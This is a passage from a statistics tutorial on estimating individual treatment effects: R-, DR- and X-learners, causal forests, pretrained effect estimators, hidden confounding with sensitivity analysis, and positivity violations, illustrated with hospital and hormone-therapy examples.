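In simulations by Künzel and colleagues, the X-learner was never the worst of the three learners, but it wasn't always the best. They recommend it unless there is strong reason to believe that the effect is mostly zero. Its weakness is that errors in the outcome models carry over into the imputed effects. If μ̂₀ is five points too high for some group, the imputed effect for every treated person in that group is five points too low. The propensity score can't correct this, because the X-learner uses it only to choose the weights in the last step.

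### The R-learner

The R-learner, which Nie and Wager developed, builds the propensity score into the estimation of the effect itself. The R refers to residuals and to the statistician Robinson, whose 1988 work it uses. It starts from the rearranged mixture identity, with m(x) for the observed risk:

m(x) = μ₀(x) + e(x) · τ(x).

A person's own outcome is μ₀(x) + T · τ(x) plus random variation. Subtracting m(x) removes the untreated risk and leaves

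Y − m(x) = (T − e(x)) · τ(x) + random variation.

The effect is therefore the slope that relates people's unexpected treatment to their unexpected outcomes. The R-learner estimates it as follows.

1. Fit a risk model m̂(x) that predicts Y without using T, and a model ê(x) that predicts T.
2. For each person, calculate the residuals Y − m̂(X) and T − ê(X), using models fitted to other people's data.
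3. Find the function τ that minimises the R-loss, usually with a penalty for complexity:

Σ [(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) − (Tᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) · τ(Xᵢ)]².

In the example, the overall death rate is 14%. The rate among treated patients is 4 percentage points lower, so their outcome residual is −0.04, and their treatment residual is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The rate among untreated patients is 16 points higher, so their outcome residual is 0.16, and their treatment residual is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. Dividing the outcome residual by the treatment residual gives −0.20 in both groups.

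Nie and Wager tested the R-learner on a study of phone calls that encouraged Americans to vote. The researchers who ran the study had assigned about 59,000 of its 1.9 million people to receive a call. The chance of being assigned a call varied with the state and the competitiveness of the election. A simple comparison of the two groups suggested that a call raised turnout by four percentage points. After adjustment for the different chances, any effect had to be smaller than one point.

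The true effect was close to zero, so Nie and Wager could add an artificial effect of known size and check how well different methods recovered it. They used boosted trees, a flexible method, for the risk model and the propensity score. The typical error was about 2.2 percentage points when they used the simpler lasso for the effect, about 3.5 points when they used boosted trees for it, and about 6.4 points with a popular method that used flexible trees throughout. The R-learner could use a flexible method for turnout, which depended on people's features in complicated ways, and a simpler one for the added effect, which had a fairly simple form.

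The R-loss also helps analysts choose between effect models, which is otherwise difficult because nobody observes an individual effect. In the phone-call data, the lasso was the better model and had the lower loss on held-out data, but only slightly (0.1781 versus 0.1783). Most of the loss came from random variation in who voted, so an analyst with a smaller dataset might easily have chosen the worse model.

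The R-learner can tolerate quite inaccurate models in step 1. For one class of regression methods, Nie and Wager prove that its error shrinks as fast as if the analyst had known m(x) and e(x) exactly, provided that the errors in step 1 fall by slightly more than half each time the amount of data grows sixteenfold.

This guarantee requires propensity scores that are not close to 0 or 1. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) shows why by rewriting the R-learner as a weighted regression, in which each patient's weight is (T − e(x))². The average weight is 0.16 when e(x) is 0.8, but only about 0.01 when e(x) is 0.99. Patients whom doctors nearly always treat therefore have almost no influence on the estimate, and their estimated effects come mostly from what happened to other patients.

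### The DR-learner

The "DR" in DR-learner stands for "doubly robust". *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) analyses a version of the DR-learner that divides the data into three parts.

1. Fit the propensity model ê(x) on one part of the data.
2. Fit the outcome models μ̂₁(x) and μ̂₀(x) on another part.
3. For each person in the remaining part, calculate the pseudo-outcome

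φ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + (T − ê(X)) / [ê(X) · (1 − ê(X))] · (Y − μ̂_T(X)),

where μ̂_T(X) is the predicted outcome under the treatment that the person actually received.

4. Fit a model that predicts φ from X. Its predictions are the estimated effects.
5. If desired, repeat the procedure with the three parts in different roles, and average the results.

The pseudo-outcome is the T-learner's estimate plus a correction. The correction is the person's outcome minus its predicted value, multiplied by 1/ê(X) for treated people and −1/(1 − ê(X)) for untreated people. Each step uses separate data because a model fitted to a person's own outcome would partly reproduce its random variation, making the correction too small.

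In the example, the T-learner's estimate is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. The fraction is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for treated patients and −1/0.2 = −5 for untreated patients.

| Patient | Number | Calculation | Pseudo-outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, died | 80 | −0.20 + 1.25 × (1 − 0.10) | 0.925 |
| Treated, survived | 720 | −0.20 + 1.25 × (0 − 0.10) | −0.325 |
| Untreated, died | 60 | −0.20 − 5 × (1 − 0.30) | −3.7 |
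| Untreated, survived | 140 | −0.20 − 5 × (0 − 0.30) | 1.3 |

Values like 1.3 and −3.7 can't be the effect of treatment on one person, because treatment can cause or prevent at most one death per patient. The values are large because only one patient in five went untreated, so each untreated patient has to represent five patients. An untreated patient who survived did better than the predicted 30% risk of death, which is weak evidence that patients can manage without treatment, and the formula multiplies the gap between outcome and prediction by five.

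Averages are meaningful because the large positive and negative values cancel out. The pseudo-outcomes of the 1,000 patients add up to 74 − 234 − 222 + 182 = −200, an average of −0.20. Step 4 averages the pseudo-outcomes of people with similar features. *Methodological Details*, the documentation for the statistics package tidyhte, points out that the estimates are unbiased if this step simply takes the average within each subgroup.

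The pseudo-outcome is doubly robust because its average is correct if either the propensity score or the outcome models are correct. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts that 10% of untreated patients will die. The T-learner would then estimate an effect of zero. But the actual death rate among untreated patients is 20 percentage points higher than predicted, and multiplying this 0.20 by −5 gives them an average correction of −1. A fifth of patients are untreated, so the correction averages −0.20 across all patients, which is the true effect.

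If the outcome models are right but the analyst uses a propensity score of 0.5, the estimate is still −0.20, because the prediction errors average zero in both groups and still do after being multiplied by the wrong number. With both mistakes, the estimate is −0.08. Kennedy proves more generally that the extra error depends on the product of the errors in the two kinds of model, so two fairly small errors produce a much smaller one.

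Kennedy also compared the doubly robust method with the T-learner in a simulation of 1,000 people. The outcome followed a jagged curve and treatment had no effect. The propensity score was 0.1 for half the people and 0.9 for the rest. The T-learner's curves for treated and untreated people had different errors, so it estimated effects that didn't exist. Over 500 simulations, the doubly robust method's squared bias was about one hundredth of the T-learner's.

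A simpler pseudo-outcome uses only the propensity score: (T − e(X)) · Y / [e(X) · (1 − e(X))]. Its average equals the treatment effect when the propensity score is correct, but in Kennedy's simulations its estimates had nearly twenty times the variance.

The DR-learner also has trouble with propensity scores near 0 or 1. If e(x) were 0.99 in the example, an untreated patient who died would have a pseudo-outcome of about −70, and a few such patients could determine the estimate for all similar patients.

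### Causal forests

A causal forest changes the prediction method itself, so Künzel and colleagues don't count it as a meta-learner. Its trees divide people into groups with different treatment effects, rather than into groups with similar outcomes as an ordinary random forest does. Each tree estimates a person's treatment effect as the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people in that person's group, and the forest averages these estimates.

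Radcliffe and Surry had been developing single trees of this kind since the 1990s. They warn against choosing groups by the difference in uplift alone, without accounting for group size, because small groups often show large differences by chance. "Honest" forests also use separate data to form the groups and to estimate the effects, so that the same chance result can't influence both.

In Künzel and colleagues' simulations, causal forests did about as well as meta-learners that used random forests as the base learner. Meta-learners that used other base learners sometimes did much better.

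### Trial data and observational data

In a randomised trial, the researchers know e(x) because they set it, so they can put the true value into the X-, R- and DR-learners. The DR-learner's pseudo-outcome will then have the right average even if the outcome models are poor. The researchers still need to use the right value for each person, as the phone-call study shows.

With observational data, analysts have to estimate e(x) and assume exchangeability. None of the five learners, nor a causal forest, can correct for an unrecorded confounder. Double robustness doesn't help, because the outcome and propensity models would both be missing that confounder.

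*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for developing treatment recommendations from medical records and applies it to patients in hospital with heart failure who develop kidney injury. Doctors must decide how much diuretic to give these patients, balancing removing excess fluid against maintaining blood flow to the organs.

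Gutman and colleagues advise analysts to choose a single decision at a specific time and use only information available before it. They also recommend estimating a range of plausible effects for each patient that allows for some unrecorded confounding. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the system can leave the decision to the doctor. They conclude that their recommendations could improve on current practice, but this conclusion is also based on observational records and so depends on the same assumptions.

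### Pretrained effect estimators

Since 2025, researchers have developed neural networks that estimate effects in a new dataset without further training. These prior-data fitted networks learn from synthetic datasets to perform Bayesian inference on the data they are given (*MapPFN*, 2026).

The developers write a program that generates many artificial datasets, each with its own relationships between features, treatment and outcome. Because they set these relationships, they know the effect of treatment in every dataset. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to take a whole dataset as input and predict outcomes or effects. A user gives the trained network a table of real records and receives estimates in a single pass. Most of the computing happens once, during training, and *Do-PFN* (2025) calls this amortised inference.

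The choice of artificial training datasets determines the assumptions behind the network's estimates. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) describes two examples. CausalPFN's training datasets satisfy exchangeability. Do-PFN's training datasets come from simulated interventions in a wide variety of causal systems, so that users don't have to specify which variables cause which. The same paper notes that research on these networks has shown at most that their estimates approach the truth as the data grow. That research hasn't established how the errors behave in large samples, which analysts need to know to construct reliable confidence intervals.

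*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (September 2026) compared pretrained effect estimators with S-, X- and DR-learners. All three learners used TabPFN, a network pretrained for ordinary prediction on tabular data, as their base learner. The table shows average errors in settings where adjusting for recorded confounders was enough to identify the effect, under default conditions and conditions the paper labels "severe".

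| Method | Default | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.451 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.383 |
| CausalFM, a similar network | 0.233 | 0.273 |
| TabPFN with S-learner | 0.197 | 0.268 |
| TabPFN with X-learner | 0.153 | 0.308 |
| TabPFN with DR-learner | 0.143 | 0.289 |

Under default conditions, all three meta-learners had lower average errors than the networks built to estimate effects, though some of their ranges across runs overlapped. Under severe conditions, the S-learner and CausalFM had nearly equal errors. CausalPFN's error rose to 0.485 in a default setting where adjusting for recorded confounders was not enough and the effect had to be estimated through an intermediate variable. This is expected because its training data always satisfied exchangeability. A meta-learner that uses a pretrained prediction model is therefore a strong alternative to a pretrained effect estimator.

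### When text reveals the treatment

Language models can supply uplift models with information that ordinary tables leave out. In *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied how discounts affect the next day's sales value at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. They used a small language model to turn each product's title into numbers, which they gave to an uplift model along with the product's other features. A title may show whether a product is an everyday necessity or a niche item, which could affect how customers respond to a discount.

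The text may reveal whether the product received the discount. If staff add the word "clearance" to a title after deciding to cut the price, the word helps to predict recorded sales. An uplift model can then attribute the extra sales to the word instead of to T, so changing T from 0 to 1 will alter its prediction too little. When JD.com later uses the model to choose prices, "clearance" won't be in the title yet because nobody has decided to cut the price.

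Randomisation doesn't prevent this kind of treatment leakage, because it makes T independent of everything recorded before assignment, but not of text that someone edits afterwards.

Feng and colleagues propose a penalty for leakage and add it to a network with separate outputs for discounted and full-price sales. Both outputs use a shared summary of the product's features. During training, a second, smaller network learns to predict T from this summary, and the main network's penalty increases as those predictions improve. This discourages the main network from including information about T in the summary, but the separate outputs can still differ.

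To test the penalty, they used records from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers and added an artificial feature that partly revealed who had received the treatment. The feature's correlation with the outcome was about 0.74 in the training data but only about 0.06 in the test data. They measured how well each model ranked customers by uplift, on a scale where random ranking scores about 0. The model scored −0.066 without the penalty and 0.113 with it. With weight decay instead, a standard method of keeping a network's parameters small, it scored −0.075, so the improvement didn't come from simplifying the network in general.

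Without the artificial feature, the penalty made no detectable difference. The test used only one artificial feature and five random starting points for each comparison. The feature still revealed the treatment in the test data, so Feng and colleagues caution that the scores don't cleanly measure how well the models rank causal effects.

The penalty also improved the model's ranking on about a million records from JD.com's randomised pricing trial. Among the 30% of products that the model ranked highest, the effect of a discount exceeded the average effect by 0.258 units of sales value with the penalty and 0.106 without it. JD.com then tested its complete new pricing policy for a week, and sales volume was 5.45% higher than in the control group. That test doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. Feng and colleagues also don't claim that the product titles in their data leaked the treatment.

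The JD.com model also ranked products by the effect on the logarithm of sales, which can give a different order from ranking them by the effect on sales. A discount that raises sales from 1 to 3 has a larger effect on the logarithmic scale than one that raises them from 100 to 150, but it brings in far less money.

Feng and colleagues point out that their penalty can't turn text written after a decision into valid information from before it. The penalty may also remove useful information that happens to correlate with treatment in a small sample. A company that keeps dated versions of its product titles can avoid the problem more simply by training the model on the version that predates the pricing decision.

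## What if the reasons for past treatment were not recorded?

A doctor may treat a patient because they are grey, confused or struggling to breathe, but the record may contain only age, diagnosis and test results. Treated and untreated patients with identical records can then differ in how ill they are. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome. It violates exchangeability, so none of the meta-learners can correct for it.

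Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded features. Half look ill to the doctor and half look well, but nobody writes this down. The treatment helps both groups.

| How the patient looks | Treated | Untreated | Death rate if treated | Death rate if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 400 | 100 | 30% | 40% |
| Well | 100 | 400 | 5% | 10% |

Treating everyone instead of no one would lower the death rate from 25% to 17.5%. But an analyst who has only the records would conclude that treatment raises the risk of death by 9 percentage points, because 125 of the 500 treated patients die (25%), compared with 80 of the 500 untreated patients (16%).

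More data would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer without correcting it. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 14 percentage points of harm. With a million, it runs from 8.8 to 9.2. A more accurate model wouldn't help either, because 25% and 16% are the correct death rates for treated and untreated patients with these features, and a perfect model would predict those same rates.

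Gutman and colleagues point out that hospitals can reduce this kind of uncertainty by recording the missing factor. If a nurse had noted how each patient looked, the analyst could have compared similar patients and found benefits of 10 points and 5 points. For their study of heart failure, they visited the wards and asked doctors what influenced their decisions. The hospital's records covered every factor the doctors named, which makes hidden confounding less likely, though doctors may not be aware of everything that influences them.

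### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hidden differences can also make a treatment look better than it is if healthier people are more likely to take it. Hormone therapy for menopause is the best-known example. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because the hormones seemed to protect the heart. A 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies found that women taking oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease of women who took no hormones (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84), and women taking oestrogen alone had 0.70 times the risk. *Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* (2001) reports that the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 70,533 postmenopausal women, also found a lower risk among current users.

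The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take the combined hormones or a placebo. In 2002 it reported that women assigned to hormones developed coronary heart disease at a rate 29% higher than those assigned to the placebo (hazard ratio 1.29, 1.02 to 1.63).

Confounding explains part of the disagreement. *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* notes that women who took hormones tended to be healthier and of higher socioeconomic status, and were more likely to exercise and seek medical care.

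Timing explains another part of the difference between the trial and the observational studies. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005) compared the trial with the Women's Health Initiative's own observational study of 53,054 women. Adjusted only for age, the observational hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots in the veins were 39% to 48% lower than the trial's. The hazard ratios tended to fall the longer women had been taking hormones, and most of the observational evidence came from long-term users. The commentary *Point* explains that women already taking hormones when a study began were mostly past the early period of higher risk. Once Prentice and colleagues accounted for confounding and time since starting, the two studies gave rather similar results, although some difference remained for stroke.

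Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as a series of imitation trials, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up. It was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the rest. They concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the disagreement with the trial. But their estimates are imprecise. The interval around 1.42 runs from 0.92 to 2.20, so this analysis alone couldn't have established that hormones cause harm early on.

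The trial itself shows a similar pattern. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives its relative risks as 0.89 for women less than ten years past menopause, 1.22 for those ten to nineteen years past it, and 1.71 for those twenty or more years past it. A risk model trained on the older studies would have correctly predicted less heart disease among women taking hormones, but it would have been a poor guide for a 65-year-old woman deciding whether to start.

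Large disagreements between trials and observational studies are common. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* cites reviews that found generally good agreement, but in one of those reviews the odds ratios differed by more than 50% in 62% of the comparisons.

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Nobody can measure hidden confounding from the records alone, but an analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be to change a decision. This is called sensitivity analysis. A common version is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Tan proposed in 2006. Let e(x) be the propensity score, and let e(x, u) be the probability of treatment for someone who also has the hidden characteristics u. The model assumes that

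1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ.

Knowing the hidden factor can therefore multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ (gamma). If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, a patient whose chance of treatment is estimated from their records at 50% could have had a true chance anywhere from 33% to 67%.

In the earlier comparison of meta-learners, doctors treated 800 of the 1,000 patients and left 200 untreated. Of the treated patients, 10% died, and of the untreated patients, 30% died. Under exchangeability, the effect is −20 percentage points. Without exchangeability, the analyst needs two death rates that nobody observed: q₀, the rate at which the treated patients would have died without treatment, and q₁, the rate at which the untreated patients would have died with it.

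The model limits both rates. By Bayes' rule, if some kind of patient makes up a given share of the untreated group, it makes up between 1/Γ and Γ times that share of the treated group. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) describes this as a reweighting of the outcomes that were observed. With p₁ and p₀ for the observed death rates of treated and untreated patients,

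p₀/Γ ≤ q₀ ≤ Γ · p₀ and p₁/Γ ≤ q₁ ≤ Γ · p₁.

The same limits apply to survival rates, which sometimes narrows the range further. The average death rates for all 1,000 patients are then

μ₁ = e · p₁ + (1 − e) · q₁ and μ₀ = (1 − e) · p₀ + e · q₀.

Suppose Γ is 2. In the case least favourable to treatment, q₁ is 20% and q₀ is 15%. Then μ₁ is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%, and μ₀ is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 15% = 18%, so treatment still prevents six deaths per hundred patients.

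| Γ | Most favourable effect (points) | Least favourable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| 1.5 | −32.7 | −11.0 |
| 2 | −45.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | −58.7 | 0.0 |
| 4 | −63.5 | +4.0 |

A hospital that judges treatments by the least favourable case would recommend this one if Γ is below 3 and advise against it if Γ is above 3. If the side effects were bad enough that the hospital required a benefit of more than six points, the recommendation would already change at Γ = 2.

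The formulas give a simple rule. In the least favourable case, μ₁/μ₀ equals Γ · p₁/p₀, so a treatment that appears to help could be useless once Γ reaches p₀/p₁, which here is 30%/10% = 3. The share of patients treated makes no difference. (The rule holds as long as the two observed death rates add up to no more than 100%.)

A doctor can judge a value of Γ more easily by seeing what it implies. Suppose 350 of the 1,000 patients are frail, and 40% of them die with or without treatment, while the other 650 all survive. If doctors treat 200 of the frail patients (57%) and 600 of the others (92%), then 80 of the 800 treated patients die and 60 of the 200 untreated patients die. These figures match the recorded ones, even though the treatment has no effect in this example. The hospital's doctors may know whether they treat frail patients that much less often than others.

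In the first example, treatment appeared to raise the death rate by 9 points, and a Γ of 25/16, or about 1.6, would be enough to explain that apparent harm. The doctors' actual behaviour corresponds to a Γ of 4, since they treated patients who looked ill at odds of 4 to 1 when the records suggested even odds. With Γ set to 4, the effect could be anything from a 24-point fall in the death rate to a 43-point rise, which includes the true effect but is too wide a range to guide a decision.

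The same arithmetic suggests that a Γ of about 1.5 could reduce the early hormone studies' relative risk of 0.66 to no effect, and that a Γ of about 2 could turn it into the trial's 29% increase. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) develops this kind of comparison into a statistical test. If the range for a given Γ is inconsistent with a trial's result, hidden confounding must be stronger than that Γ allows. But the trial and the records must cover the same treatment in comparable people. For hormones, the differences in timing would have made confounding look stronger than it was.

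Γ also has to cover the most extreme patients, so if a hidden factor almost entirely determined the treatment of a few people, Γ must be very large for everyone. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022) therefore limits the overall strength of confounding instead of its maximum, which can give narrower ranges.

### Risk scores that allow for hidden reasons

Unrecorded reasons for treatment also distort predictions of untreated risk. American housing agencies use surveys to score how vulnerable homeless people are. A caseworker may learn in conversation that someone has suffered domestic violence, and find them housing for that reason without recording it. A score trained on the people who remain without housing will then underestimate the risk of going without it, because the training data leaves out people whose risk was higher than their records showed.

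*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from inverse propensity weighting, which gives untreated people extra weight so that they also represent similar people who were treated. These weights are uncertain when some reasons for treatment were not recorded, so the method chooses the risk score that performs best under the least favourable weights. The weights can vary only within a limit set by Γ, and they must make the reweighted group resemble the whole population in its recorded features. Edmonds and colleagues also assume "historical rationality", meaning that the caseworkers' unrecorded information helped them, on average, to choose people at greater risk.

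The method was tested on 15 public datasets with known outcomes. Each test simulated decisions about whom to treat, then hid the outcomes of the people treated. In some simulations, the odds of treatment for people with the same features depended on how they would fare without it. The table shows the calibration error, where lower is better.

| Difference in odds due to the hidden factor | Ordinary weighting | Doubly robust | Robust score, Γ = 2.7 | Robust score, Γ = 55 |
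|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061 | 0.066 | 0.074 | 0.115 |
| 7-fold | 0.146 | 0.139 | 0.119 | 0.131 |
| 55-fold | 0.253 | 0.235 | 0.211 | 0.167 |

The largest improvement over the doubly robust method, 28.9%, came with the extreme 55-fold difference. Even then, the robust score predicted outcomes only slightly better than giving everyone a 50% risk. It also ranked people hardly any better than ordinary weighting did (its correlation with the best available ranking was 0.503, compared with 0.489). An agency that helps everyone above a certain risk could therefore benefit more from the robust score than one that fills a fixed number of places from the top of a list.

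Protecting against a hidden factor made predictions worse when there was none. The rationality assumption can also make them worse. In simulations with a 7-fold difference where the hidden information led decision-makers to favour people at lower risk, the robust score had an error of 0.149, compared with 0.137 for ordinary weighting. Dropping the assumption reduced the robust score's error to 0.111. An agency therefore needs to know something about how its caseworkers made decisions before it uses the method.

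### When should a system withhold its advice?

Gutman and colleagues' system leaves the decision to the doctor if the range of plausible effects includes zero, or if doctors chose one option so often for similar patients that there is little to compare.

They applied these rules to 530 hospital stays by heart-failure patients with kidney injury. The second rule left 69 stays without advice. For the first rule, they set Γ at about 1.1, which allows hidden confounding to shift a 50% chance of treatment only to between 47.5% and 52.5%. Even this small allowance removed recommendations for another 139 stays, about 30% of those remaining. Together, the two rules left more than a third of the stays without advice.

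Gutman and colleagues evaluated their recommendations mainly before making this second cut. They measured how far creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, returned to its level on admission. The average return was 22% under the doctors' actual decisions and an estimated 46% and 41% under the two best models. But the estimate for reducing every patient's diuretic dose was 38%, and neither model was significantly better. The two models' estimates of individual effects also had a correlation of only 0.22. The researchers advise treating such low agreement as a warning sign that may indicate hidden confounding. The data therefore support lower doses in general more than tailored advice, at least for the kidneys. However, reducing everyone's dose seemed to lead to more readmissions for heart failure than current care.

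Withholding advice protects patients from a confident recommendation that rests on a small hidden bias. But those patients then receive whatever their doctors would have chosen, which may be worse. In the worked example with Γ = 3, the plausible effects range from 59 fewer deaths per hundred patients to no difference. A system that withholds advice whenever the range includes zero would give none here, even though none of the effects in that range is an increase in deaths.

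The rule also favours treatments with large relative effects over those with large absolute effects. A treatment that appears to cut deaths from 50% to 40% is no longer recommended at Γ = 1.25, while one that appears to cut them from 3% to 1% stays recommended until Γ = 3. If both estimates are right, the first saves ten lives per hundred patients and the second saves two. Gutman and colleagues advise trying several levels of uncertainty to see how many recommendations remain and how patients would fare under them. A hospital could also use the cases where the rule withholds a recommendation to decide where a randomised trial, or one more item on the admission form, would be most useful.

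## What if past practice always treated certain cases?

Even if the records include every reason for treatment, the hospital can learn from them what happens without treatment only if some patients went untreated. In the invented ward, doctors treat 95% of asthmatics intensively. Of these, 8% die, compared with 25% of those sent home. Out of 1,000 asthmatics, only 50 go home, so the 95% confidence interval for their death rate is wide, from about 13% to 37%. The whole interval is still above 8%, so the hospital can tell that treatment helps.

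Suppose doctors become more cautious and treat 99.5% of asthmatics, so that only five go home. If one of the five dies, the estimated death rate is 20%, with an interval from under 1% to 72%. The chance that all five survive is nearly one in four, and home would then look safer than intensive care. Once doctors treat every asthmatic, the records contain no information about what happens to asthmatics who are sent home.

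| Share of asthmatics treated | Number sent home | Weight on each | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 6 points |
| 99.5% | 5 | 200 | 19 points |
| 100% | 0 | Undefined | No estimate |

The weights are the inverse propensity weights for untreated patients, 1/(1 − e). With a weight of 200, one more death among the five raises the estimated home death rate by 20 percentage points. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, present a general limit on precision. For n patients with the same features, the variance of a standard large-sample estimate can't be lower than

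(1/n) · [Var(Y(1))/e + Var(Y(0))/(1 − e)],

unless the analyst makes further assumptions. As e approaches 1, the second term grows without limit.

### Rules and accidents

A structural violation of positivity occurs when a rule or a physical fact excludes one option. *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (Aurensanz-Crespo, Rodríguez-Leal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comparison of two antibiotics for pneumonia, in which patients who are allergic to one will always receive the other. In a chance violation, both options were open, but nobody in the data happened to receive one of them.

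Some structural gaps don't matter. For example, nobody needs to know how well a drug works in people who are allergic to it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that when the propensity score is exactly 0 or 1, it is philosophically difficult even to think about the other potential outcome. The gap in the pneumonia data did matter, because the researchers needed to know how asthmatics would fare at home.

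More data can fill a chance gap but not a structural one. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, therefore treat chance violations as a problem of estimation and structural violations as a problem of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave the effect unknown. Filling a chance gap may still take an impractical amount of data. If doctors send home one asthmatic in a thousand, the hospital needs about 50,000 asthmatics to observe 50 who were sent home. And if the features include something as finely graded as exact age, some gaps will remain in any finite dataset.

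An analyst can't tell from the data alone whether a group is empty because of a rule or by chance. A hospital that sends home one asthmatic in 1,000 on average has a 37% chance of sending home none of its next 1,000, and its records would then look just like those of a hospital with a strict rule. Zivich and colleagues give an example in which all 15 people with certain features received the action. If each person had a 1% chance of going without it, all 15 would receive it 86% of the time, though Zivich and colleagues describe that result as bad luck. To distinguish a rule from chance, an analyst has to read the hospital's protocol or ask its doctors.

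Researchers often skip this step. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 never mentioned positivity and only 20 reported checking for violations.

### What the estimators do with an empty group

Suppose the ward treats all 1,000 asthmatics and continues to treat 20% of its 1,000 other patients, whose death rates are 7% with treatment and 12% at home. Different methods give different answers for asthmatics:

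| Method | Estimated death rate at home | Estimated effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 13% | −5 points |
| Logistic regression | 13.6% | −5.6 points |
| T-learner with decision trees | 12% | −4 points |
| S-learner with a tree that splits on asthma first | 8% | 0 |
| Inverse weighting or DR-learner | Division by zero | None |
| Truth | 25% | −17 points |

The linear regression applies the 5-point benefit seen in other patients to asthmatics. Adding an interaction between asthma and treatment wouldn't help, because it would be identical to the asthma feature when every asthmatic is treated. The T-learner's model of untreated patients was trained without any asthmatics, so it predicts the same 12% for everyone. The S-learner's tree puts asthmatics in a group where everyone received treatment, so changing T doesn't change its prediction for them.

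Nothing in these results shows that the estimates are unreliable. The linear regression's estimate of 13% has a 95% interval of about 8% to 18%, which excludes the true value and is narrower than the interval from 50 real patients at home. Bonvini and colleagues explain that regression can hide the high variance caused by poor overlap only by extrapolating, which replaces variance with bias.

Such errors can reverse a decision. The T-learner estimates a 4-point benefit for asthmatics and a 5-point benefit for everyone else, so a hospital with 1,000 intensive places would give them to patients without asthma. This would lead to the same 120 extra deaths as following the risk model, even though the hospital is using an uplift model.

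When the true propensity score is exactly 1, the estimated score is often slightly below 1, so the method still returns a number and the problem is easier to overlook than a division by zero. Zivich and colleagues estimated propensity scores with a random forest and found that the result depended on the minimum number of people allowed in each final group of a tree. With a minimum of ten, the scores were close to those from logistic regression, but with a minimum of five, the calculation could divide by zero. They conclude that flexible machine learning doesn't fix violations of positivity.

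Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues compared matching, inverse weighting, outcome regression and a doubly robust method in simulations. They reduced the overlap between the propensity scores of treated and untreated people from 80% to 20%. At 50% overlap or below, all four methods estimated the average effect across everyone poorly, and at low overlap their 95% intervals included the true effect far less than 95% of the time.

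Outcome regression did much better at estimating the effect on only the treated people, even with little overlap, probably because of how the simulation was designed. Estimating this effect requires predicting only their risk without treatment, which followed exactly the kind of curve that the regression fits, so extrapolation worked. Their risk with treatment jumped at a propensity score of one half, which a smooth curve can't reproduce. Real patients' risks may not follow such a curve with or without treatment.

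### Why more features make it worse

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that recording more about each patient, a natural response to hidden confounding, reduces overlap. The more an analyst knows about patients, the easier it is to predict who was treated.

Small differences between treated and untreated patients add up quickly. Suppose a hospital treats half its patients and records unrelated yes-or-no features, each present in 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. With one feature, every patient's propensity score is either 0.4 or 0.6. With ten features, 82% of patients have a score between 0.1 and 0.9, but with a hundred features, only 6% do.

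D'Amour and colleagues prove a general limit. Let a be the accuracy of the best possible classifier that guesses from the features who was treated. Among people with propensity scores between η and 1 − η, even this classifier is wrong at least a fraction η of the time. If these people make up a share s of the population, they account for errors of at least s · η, and total errors are 1 − a. Therefore

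s ≤ (1 − a)/η.

If the classifier is 99% accurate, at most 10% of people can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. At 95% accuracy, at most half can.

Text makes this problem severe. An admission note may contain hundreds of words about how a patient looks, what the doctor fears and which bed is free. These details can include reasons for treatment that a table of test results leaves out. But a language model will predict the treatment almost perfectly from a phrase like "needs intensive care", and few patients with that phrase in their notes will have gone home. Using only text written before the decision would have solved the problem of the "clearance" label at JD.com, but it doesn't help here because the words describe real reasons for the decision.

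D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for ways to remove information about treatment from the features while still controlling for confounding. This works for details that affect treatment but not the outcome, such as which doctor was on duty, but fails for details that affect both. If the analyst drops asthma from the ward's records, treated and untreated patients overlap again, but the estimated benefit for everyone is 4.2 points, which is wrong for asthmatics and slightly wrong for the others.

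### Changing the question

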